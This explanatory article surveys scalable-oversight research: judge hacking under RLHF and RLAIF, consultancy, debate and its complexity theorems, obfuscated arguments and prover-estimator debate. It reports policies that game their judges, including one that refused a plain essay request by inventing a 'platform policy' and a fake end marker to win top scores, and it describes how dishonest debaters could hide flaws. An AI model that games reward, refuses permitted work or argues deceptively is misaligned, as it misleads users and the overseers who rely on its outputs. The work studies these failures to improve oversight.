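# Using interaction between AI models to supervise them: debate, market making and related schemes

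## Supervision by a single judge, and what a second model adds

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor could not do, or easily check, alone. In one family of proposals, AI models respond to each other and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, evaluates the result. In debate, two models argue and one gains what the other loses. In market making, one model predicts what the judge will finally believe and a second model tries to change the prediction. In prover-verifier games, a model writes a justified answer and a weaker model checks it. Other designs have the models cooperate. In all of them, the hope is that the exchange will reveal truths a judge would miss when looking at one model's answer. Experiments so far have produced mixed results on how reliably this happens.

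In single-model supervision, the usual practice, a judge scores one model's output, and no second model is rewarded for challenging it. The case for interactive schemes starts from the ways this simpler practice fails.

### How a judge's ratings become a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. A short program can compute the reward for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but not for a summary of a long document or a piece of open-ended research, so somebody has to judge those outputs.

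In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a sample of outputs, and developers train a reward model to imitate those ratings. The policy then trains against the reward model, because people are too slow and expensive to rate every output. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the true reward, which is whether the answer is correct, from the human reward, which is whether a person with a few minutes to check it thinks it is correct. Both differ from the training reward, which is the reward model's prediction of that person's judgment and the only one of the three used to train the policy. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the outputs instead of a person, and its judgment is used directly as the reward. The reward can be, for instance, the model's confidence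 in "yes" over "no" when asked whether a solution is correct.

Random mistakes by the judge would mostly add noise. Systematic mistakes are worse, because training pushes the policy towards them. Reward hacking is the name for raising the reward by exploiting errors in how it is given, without doing the task better; when the error belongs to the judge, it is judge hacking. A little algebra from Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows where the room for it lies. Let *a* be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

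*p* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

and it overstates the policy's accuracy by *p* − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am*, which can never exceed 1 − *a*. A policy can therefore earn more reward by being right more often (raising *a*) or by being wrong more persuasively (raising *f*). On hard tasks *a* is low, there are plenty of wrong answers to make persuasive, and the second route may well be the easier one.

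Zhou trained small Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics, with the same model writing answers and judging them without an answer key. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The inflation did not appear when Zhou instead rewarded matches with the true answer, so the judge's reward caused it, not the training method. The setting was artificial because Zhou had the model answer without written reasoning to hold its accuracy down. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was far higher and the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank to around 10 percentage points, as expected from the bound.

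The errors can look ordinary. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained under a judge nearly five times its size. The policy was asked how many pictures three people drew altogether if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer with a score of 0.82 out of 1. Across twelve pairings of policy and judge, accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings where Wang logged it. In the worst case, the judge ended up accepting almost every answer from a policy whose accuracy had fallen from 33% to 2%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026),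 reports the same pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy with a much larger policy and a lone judge.

The best-known evidence that people are no better as judges is weaker than it first looked. Wen and colleagues had paid evaluators check answers about long stories, and short programs, before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points with hardly any gain in correctness, and in one setting the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65%. But ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination of the code, found that the training set-up cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story at all. Under those conditions, a policy can learn only to sound right. When the re-examination re-ran one setting with full stories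 and a newer base model, reward hacking vanished and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. It did not repeat the human trials, and it accepts that training on human approval creates some incentive to mislead. The size of the effect in an ordinary RLHF pipeline remains unknown.

### A stronger judge: the March 2026 study

The natural response is to improve the judge. Models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering do better on hard problems, so they should also make better judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested this in training, not just on a fixed set of examples.

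In one study, researchers used a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and had it score responses to general user requests from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score immediately, while others were also trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B), and the gold-standard judge scored the resulting policies on a thousand held-out requests.

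The policies trained with plain judges hacked the reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then collapsed. A larger plain judge delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and neither detailed scoring rubrics nor a penalty for drifting from the original model helped. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges seemed to avoid this problem. Under them, the policies' gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply.

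Liu and colleagues inspected about a hundred outputs, and all of them followed the same strategy. For example, when the Llama policy was asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, it refused, citing a "platform policy". It then printed a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up the text of a policy forbidding exactly this request. The gold-standard judge took the invented policy as real and gave the output 9 out of 9. Rewriting the judge's instructions to warn against the strategy did not stop it from working.

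The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The other two policies did not reach that level, so such tricks are evidently not found in every run. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model fooled much stronger judges, including the gold-standard judge, although judge hacking is commonly described as a problem of weak judges and strong policies. In Wang's runs, judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start were fooled less deeply, so a stronger judge does seem to help.

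When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold-standard judge's reasoning, the policies again fooled only the judge that trained them. The small judges that did learn from that reasoning may have picked up the large judge's blind spots along with its standards, so policies that fooled a small judge also fooled the large one. The "gold standard" in this study was itself a single judge rather than ground truth.

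Adding more judges of the same kind has a similar limit. Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree, and they still passed 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's worked much better, reducing false acceptances from 72% to about 1%. That is a strong result for single-model supervision, and an interactive scheme ought to beat it wherever this method applies, but the method applies only where the judge can solve the problem. If the judge's own answers are usually wrong, a correct answer from the policy will usually be rejected because it doesn't match them.

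### What the second model is for

Interactive schemes try to avoid this problem by changing the judge's job. A second model is rewarded for pointing out what the first got wrong or left out, so the judge checks a particular objection or compares two cases instead of solving the problem itself. In the example of the sum of the pictures, a critic (a model that looks for faults in another's answer) need only write "5 + 8 + 28 is 41, not 31", and the judge only has to add three numbers. In the Meta and Yale study, no model was rewarded for pointing out that the platform policy did not exist.

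The argument holds only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a condition that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) states for debate. When this condition holds, a policy that expects an opponent will do best to avoid claims the opponent can refute. Otherwise, a second model may make supervision worse, since a critic rewarded for winning can gain by inventing a flaw in a correct answer as well as by finding a real one. The judge also still has blind spots, and both models now have an incentive to find them.

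Such an exchange can be used to answer a question or to train the models. In the first use, the models argue and the judge decides, but the models do not change. In the second, called optimisation, the verdict serves as a training reward and changes how the models argue next time. Evidence about one use does not automatically carry over to the other. A judge that does well on arguments from an untrained model has not been tested on arguments from a model trained on thousands of its verdicts. In the Meta and Yale study, a plain 14-billion-parameter judge matched the gold standard slightly better than the 4-billion reasoning judge on fixed examples, but the model trained against it still learned to exploit it in the ordinary way. The theory of debate is also hard to apply to models that have not been trained this way. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak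 LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that its guarantees cover only debaters that have finished training against the judge, whereas their own large experiment, like most early ones, used models without that training.

During training, accepting a wrong answer is also worse than rejecting a right one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first error reinforces the policy's flawed reasoning, while the second only withholds a reward. Someone who wants one question answered may mind both errors equally.

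### Consultancy, the one-sided comparison

Measuring what the second model contributes requires a comparison without it. The standard one is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a "worst-case variant" of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a capable advocate's support for an answer was no evidence that it was correct. Human experts took the models' roles and argued over stories that the judges could not read. Judges were right 74% of the time under consultancy and 84% under debate.

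Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself. Consultants are told to defend a wrong answer half the time, unlike ordinary assistants, and Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024 that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend, is fairer and closer to ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Open consultancy is not obviously safe, however, because judges in the 2024 experiments were just as convinced by consultants who had chosen the wrong answer as by those who had chosen the right one. Rewarding a model based on such verdicts would risk reinforcing the mistakes it already makes.

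Elasky and colleagues order the one-sided options by how much the judge sees. In plain RLAIF, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. In open consultancy, it also reads the model's defence of that answer. Debate adds an independent critic. Debate could outperform plain RLAIF just because the judge reads an explanation, so the critic's effect has to be measured by comparing debate with open consultancy.

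### Discussion without a judge

The word "debate" has a second meaning in AI research, which causes much confusion. In "multi-agent debate", several models answer the same question, read each other's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and choose a final answer by majority vote. There is no outside judge, and no model gains by refuting another.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared this procedure with a vote taken without any discussion. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B model scored 72.1%, while five copies scored 73.8% in the best discussion format and 76.9% when they voted without discussion. With Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. For both models, most of the benefit came from having five answers to count.

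They also give a mathematical reason. Suppose each model holds a weight for each possible answer, answers at random in proportion to those weights, and adds one to an answer's weight whenever it sees a model in the group give that answer. A model with weights of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. If it sees five answers from models like itself, on average three will be right and two wrong, which raises its weights to 6 and 4 and leaves it right 60% of the time. A single discussion may raise or lower a model's chance of being right, but the average change is zero. The proof assumes that models count answers and ignore the arguments for them, so it does not apply to a scheme in which a critic is rewarded for showing a judge where the error is. Results from one kind of debate are poor evidence about the other.

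### Four questions to ask of any scheme

Interactive schemes differ in many details, but four questions bring out most of what matters.

A scheme may have two advocates with opposite answers, or one author and one critic, and it may also let the judge question them. If the speakers can see evidence that the judge cannot, part of any benefit may come from their passing on that evidence rather than from better checking.

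*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version of debate that rewards each debater according to the judge's confidence in its answer. If the judge is 75% sure of answer A, the debater for A gains a little and the debater for B loses a little. The reward doesn't depend directly on which answer is true, so it favors truth only if true claims are ultimately easier to defend before this judge.

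A judge needs more ability to follow a long technical dispute than to add three numbers. Bowman wants the judge to settle on an answer only when it has fully satisfactory reasons, and otherwise to stay near 50–50 even if one side has plainly argued better. This is harder than picking a winner, and it leaves some questions undecided.

Training may produce an author, a critic and a judge, and the developer might deploy any one of them or all three together. An author trained under criticism may have to answer users with no critic present. The goal of training is then to make the author's answers more accurate, and improving the judge's verdicts during training is only a means to that.

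## Debate: the 2018 proposal and what its proof shows

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The models debate during training, and the finished model can answer users alone. The paper proves a theorem about idealised computers, but the proposal also depends on a hope about human judges that the proof doesn't cover.

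### The rules

Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a human judge.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each debater for winning.

The judge's instructions can be as simple as choosing whoever "said the most useful true thing". Alice and Bob can be two copies of one network, which keeps them evenly matched, and the network can improve by playing against itself, as Go programs do. As in RLHF, a model trained on people's verdicts would do most of the judging.

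The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge should not stop earlier because the answer seems obvious, since after Bob's first statement the judge may have forgotten about the passport. A debater who changes the subject loses. If Alice answers "Bali" with "Hawaii", she concedes that Alaska was not the best choice. A judge who saw only Alice's first answer would have had to think of Bali, the passport and the express service without help.

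The proposal's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this holds, each debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They say only experiments can settle whether it holds in a given setting. These rules, unlike those of standard consultancy, don't require anyone to lie. The reward is zero-sum to stop the debaters from working together against the judge. If both could earn a reward for seeming honest, they could agree on two lies that fit together.

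Some questions are too hard to settle within the limit. Alice may then argue that nobody can answer with confidence, and Bob can beat her by showing that somebody can. The judge has to reward a well-argued admission of ignorance, but if admitting ignorance were always the safe choice, debates would never produce answers.

### A lie about a sum

Suppose the question is the sum of eight numbers: 3, 9, 4, 7, 6, 2, 8 and 5. The judge can add two numbers but can't keep track of more. The true total is 44, and Alice says it is 47.

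Bob disputes this, so Alice has to give one total for the first four numbers and another for the last four. The two must add up to 47, because the judge can check that sum. She says 23 and 24. The 23 is right, but the 24 should be 21, and Bob challenges it. Alice now has to divide her 24 between the fifth and sixth numbers and the seventh and eighth. She says 8 and 16, and the judge confirms that these add up to 24. Bob challenges the 16. The judge looks up the last two numbers on the list, 8 and 5, and adds them to get 13, so Alice loses.

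Alice could have moved the error but not removed it, because if two parts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false too. Bob therefore always has something to challenge. If Alice had said 44 and given true subtotals, every challenge would have ended in a correct sum, and Bob would have lost.

The judge did three additions, while adding up the whole list takes seven. Doubling the list adds one round and gives the judge one more addition, so for a list of *N* numbers the judge does log₂ *N* additions, the number of times *N* can be halved before reaching 1. Alice makes one claim at the start and two more at each split, and Bob makes one challenge at each split, for a total of 3 log₂ *N* − 2 statements. That is 7 statements for eight numbers and 58 for about a million. For the longer list, the judge does 20 additions instead of about a million.

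A lone model could also show its work by writing down a running total after each number. But without Bob to tell the judge where to look, a judge with time to check one addition would find the false step one time in seven on the short list, and about one time in a million on the long one.

Irving and colleagues use the same halving to count the primes below a huge limit. Alice says how many there are in the whole range and in its lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they continue until a single number is left for the judge to test. If the range contains 2ⁿ numbers, this takes about *n* rounds. The method also works for a long computer simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob picks the half with the error, and they repeat this until one step is left.

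### What the theorem proves

A computer can add up a list without help, so we can learn little from the sum about hard questions. To study those, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. They replaced the human judge with a program that always finishes in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the question's length. If the power is 2, doubling the question's length quadruples the limit on steps. Trying every combination of yes-or-no choices is far slower, because each added choice doubles the number of combinations.

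The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer by itself. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a proof that the program can check. One example is whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with the same total. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every list, but anyone can check a proposed division by adding up both groups. In the idealised setting, NP is the limit of single-model supervision, in which the model finds a proof and the judge checks it.

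PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible proof in turn, reusing the same memory. It also includes questions about perfect play, such as whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A "yes" answer has no obvious short proof, since a proof would have to cover every reply the opponent might make.

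Nobody has proved that the three classes differ, although most complexity theorists believe they do. One of them, Aaronson (2026), put the chance that P and NP differ at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, after AI systems proved a related conjecture in November. If PSPACE equaled P, the judge in the theorem would not need the debaters.

Debate gets from NP to PSPACE by adding moves. Write *H* for the judge's program, *q* for the question and *x* and *y* for what the debaters say. A lone model that must find a checkable proof corresponds to the formula

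∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*),

which reads "there exists an *x* that *H* accepts". If Bob may reply, the formula becomes

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

or "there exists an *x* such that, for all *y*, *H* accepts". Alice makes the "there exists" choice because she needs only one statement that works. Bob makes the "for all" choice because Alice's statement has to survive every reply. The holiday question has this form: there exists a destination that is at least as good as every alternative. A judge working alone would need 999 comparisons to find the best of 1,000 destinations. If Alice and Bob play perfectly, the judge compares her choice with his and is done.

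Further rounds add more pairs of "there exists" and "for all". By a standard theorem, every question in PSPACE can be written as a chain of this kind, with polynomially many links and a quick check at the end. Debate can therefore settle any question in PSPACE, with Alice making the "there exists" choices, Bob making the "for all" choices, and the judge doing the final check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, a kind of theoretical computer.

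If the debaters are skilled, a check at the end of one debate can settle the whole question. In the smallest case, Alice has two possible opening statements and Bob has two replies to each, so four debates are possible. Suppose Bob has one winning reply to her first opening and none to her second. A skilled Alice chooses the second and wins whatever Bob does, so the judge reaches the right verdict after hearing one debate out of four. The same reasoning works for longer debates, going backwards from the end. The last speaker makes a winning statement if there is one, the speaker before avoids positions where there is one, and so on back to the opening. With 100 moves and two options at each, about 10³⁰ debates are possible, and the judge still hears only one.

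If Bob loses that one debate, the judge can infer that he had no winning reply anywhere, but only if Bob would have found one if it existed, so a win over a weak opponent proves very little.

Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that a weak judge need not, in principle, limit what a model can learn to do.

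### An experiment with six pixels

The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake, but Irving and colleagues also ran an experiment with judges that made many. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. Before the debates, the researchers trained one judge to recognise digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels and another to do so from four.

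In each game, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They named their digits at the start, then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge picked the digit it rated more likely of the two. The players were search programs, not trained models. Each ran 10,000 trial continuations before every move, with full access to the judge, so they probably played close to optimally. In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge picked any of the nine wrong digits.

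| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, both digits named at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column allows for the fact that choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten. Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for every false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies worked. Making the liar commit to one digit mattered a great deal. When the liar didn't have to, and the honest player moved first, the four-pixel judge was right only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than with random pixels. Alice's 47 in the sum is the same kind of commitment, because all her later claims have to fit it.

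OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post published with the paper, offers the explanation that an image probably contains more pixels that point convincingly to the right digit than to a wrong one. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. This may be because the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would have a white line.

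The experiment is weak evidence about arguments in language, because sentences can be false in a way that pixels cannot. The players knew more than the judge but were no more capable, and each pixel the honest player revealed gave the judge some of that information. Nobody had to follow a chain of reasoning. The experiment had no consultancy-style test in which one player chose all the pixels, so the effect of having an opponent is unknown.

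Irving and colleagues also tried debate in ordinary language, in an informal game between people. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each debater could say anything but reveal only one pixel. For example, Alice might truthfully say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green above or below the spot, and Bob now needs another lie to explain why it doesn't. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. The honest player usually won, but Irving and colleagues kept no formal results. In this game, one fact that the judge could trust was enough to make lies hard to sustain throughout the conversation, but many questions that people care about offer no such fact.

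### How much the judge has to read

A debate about a hard question could be enormously long, and human judges have limited time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of it the judge needs to read in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the fewest bits (0s and 1s) the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict, whatever the other debater does. The judge can read bits from the question's data or from the transcript, choosing each one after seeing the last. The transcript can be any length.

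Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) },

where *f* is the question, *n* is the number of bits of data and DQC is debate query complexity. O(log *n*) means at most some constant times log *n*. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with a small extra allowance, a table of hints that is the same for all questions of a given length. Put simply, if a debate can settle a question before a polynomial-time judge, another debate can settle it before a judge who reads almost nothing.

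The proof relies on a technique called cross-examination. Alice and Bob first hold their ordinary debate. Alice then writes out every step of the computation that the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If there are *m* steps, the judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits, of which log₂ *m* identify the step and three are the two inputs and the output needed to check it. For the list of eight numbers, Alice would write the running totals 3, 12, 16, 23, 29, 31, 39 and 47. Bob would point to the last one, and the judge would add 39 and 5 and get 44, not 47. Alice has to write more, but the judge ignores most of it and does one addition instead of three.

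When every bit of the data matters, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, where *n* is the number of bits in the data. Each bit has two possible values, so a judge who reads *k* bits has fewer than 2ᵏ places to look, counting every route the search could take. If *k* is below log₂ *n*, the judge would never read some bit of the data, whatever the debaters wrote. Whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s is one question where every bit matters, because changing any bit changes the answer. Letting the judge look in random places, and err up to a third of the time, lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

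Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million bits of data require only around 20 readings, however complex the question. This is optimistic, because 20 is the minimum (the base-2 logarithm of a million), and the number the proof guarantees depends on *m*. If the judge's own computation would have taken a trillion steps, the proof guarantees that 43 readings are enough, which is still far fewer than a million.

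The theorem's count is harder to convert into hours of a person's time, because each reading is one bit and the check is a single step of logic. Someone who has to decide whether a paragraph supports a conclusion must first understand the paragraph. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of readings changes when steps require human value judgements, and whether debates between real language models would produce the same saving. The saving also makes the judge depend more on Bob. If he points to the wrong step, the judge finds nothing wrong there and misses the lie.

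### What the proofs assume

Both theorems assume a judge who never errs. If the judge of the million-number sum wrongly rejected one correct addition in twenty, an honest Alice would pass all 20 checks only about 36% of the time. Cross-examination would help because it needs only one check, and using several judges would reduce random errors. Systematic errors would remain, and a perfect player would steer the debate towards them. Irving and colleagues worried in particular that people might reject a sound argument when it conflicts with what they already believe.

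The theorems also need questions that break into parts the judge can check. Addition is the ideal case. Irving and colleagues were unsure whether the method gives the right result when a judge must weigh several kinds of evidence that cannot simply be added together. Claims that involve chance can also be hard to check. If Alice simulates 100 coin tosses and reports 100 heads, Bob cannot show that any single toss is wrong, because each could have come up heads. He can object that the total is wildly improbable, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such evidence of cheating always exists.

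Finally, the debaters must play perfectly, and neither proof guarantees that training will produce perfect play. Irving and colleagues describe one way training could fail. Both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, so that when one of them starts lying again, it wins. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should put learning at the centre instead of drawing the "tempting" conclusion from the PSPACE result that people could supervise models on such problems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, list the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power among the gaps in the 2018 theory. Bob could find Alice's false subtotal by adding up the numbers himself. If she were counting primes over an astronomically large range, he might have good reason to think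 her answer wrong and still be unable to tell which half of the range contains the error.

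## When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

Early trials of debate ran into this problem. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which researchers and contractors debated physics questions about topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could use a word vaguely and decide later what it meant, so they let the opponent question a teammate of that debater who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false answer that contain a mistake neither side can locate.

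### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 100-step argument in which every step must hold. Exactly one step is false, and neither she nor Bob has any idea which. Bob knows the answer is wrong because he has solved the problem another way. But any step he disputes has a 99% chance of being true, in which case the judge will find it sound and Alice will win.

Halving the argument, as in the sum of eight numbers, doesn't help. In that example Bob could work out which subtotal was false, but here he has to guess which half contains the mistake. He must guess correctly about seven times in a row to reach the false step, which happens roughly one time in a hundred. Alice would usually win, so training on such debates would reward her for lying.

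The judge can't simply distrust every argument of this kind, because an honest one can look the same. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and a dishonest Bob insists that at least one is wrong but can't say which. The judge again sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it and another who gives each step a small chance of being wrong. The judge would have to check 50 steps to have an even chance of telling the two cases apart. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out in part, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a single step was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

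In formal logic, such arguments are easy to make. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". The second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. She can split each assertion again in a similar way, leaving exactly one false assertion among the four. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 assertions, and Alice doesn't need to know which one is false.

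A well-known example from arithmetic uses a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the difficulty. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but he can't say which range she is wrong about without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge for long, because Bob can explain that the argument relies on a notoriously hard problem. They saw no such warning sign in the physics arguments.

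It is unclear how common the problem is. Barnes and Christiano could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, but they did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes later thought it plausible that the method fails for many claims, and that the honest debaters could have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If the problem is common, debate can be trusted only when the arguments are short enough to check, or so robust that many steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong.

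### Writing out every step

The 2018 theorem avoided the problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, which would let Bob find any flaw. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives that power only to the dishonest side. If solving a task takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs at most about *T* log *T* steps, while the opponent may take any number. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is. The scheme is called doubly efficient because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's.

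In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step and the judge checks only the one Bob disputes, as in the cross-examination described earlier. Each step must be small enough for a person to judge, and the debaters must be able to predict what that person would say. An honest Bob can then check all 100 steps and find the false one. The theorem guarantees that the honest side always wins if people's judgements are consistent.

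The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because she thinks it is flawed. She must estimate how likely a person is to agree, for instance 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%. In this version, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure.

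This version needs a further condition, because small errors in many predictions could add up. If every prediction is off by at most δ, the chance of reaching a given conclusion must change by no more than *K*δ, where *K* is a fixed number. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement, though proofs often use far larger constants than practice requires.

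A more basic limit of doubly-efficient debate is that someone still has to write the whole argument, so it saves the judge's time but not the debaters'. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the same work, considers a model that has learned shortcuts no person can check directly. If the model solves a problem in 1,000 such steps, and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. Alice could instead list the 1,000 shortcuts, let Bob dispute one, and explain only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But she could then make an obfuscated argument again, by listing 1,000 shortcuts of which one is wrong without either debater knowing which.

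The post explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. In the example of the secret primes, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy falsely claims to know that it doesn't, Bob can prove that it does. This works only when Bob can make up similar problems whose answers he knows, and the post gives examples from cryptography where he can't.

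### Letting Bob be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) makes Alice the prover, who breaks claims into parts, and Bob the estimator, who says how likely each part is to be true. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities instead.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
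2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. He may say, for instance, that each is 99% likely but that one of them is certainly false.
4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the original claim. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
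5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. At the end, the judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise with each round. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

In the case of the 100 steps, Bob gives Alice's false answer a probability of 0. He then says that each step is 99% likely and that exactly one is false. These figures agree with each other, so Alice has gained nothing so far. She picks a step and says that 99% is too low. If the step is true, which happens 99 times out of 100, she gains 0.01, and otherwise she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

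0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She also gains nothing on average by saying that 99% is too high. Under the older rules, the same argument would have won 99 debates out of 100.

The result changes if Alice planted the false step and Bob doesn't know where it is. She can pick that step, say that 99% is too high and gain 0.99. Irving said in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, his 2025 post with Brown-Cohen, that the scheme needs Bob to know what Alice knows. He suggested using similar models for both roles and letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or everything she has been shown. A much stronger Alice could still make arguments that Bob can't handle.

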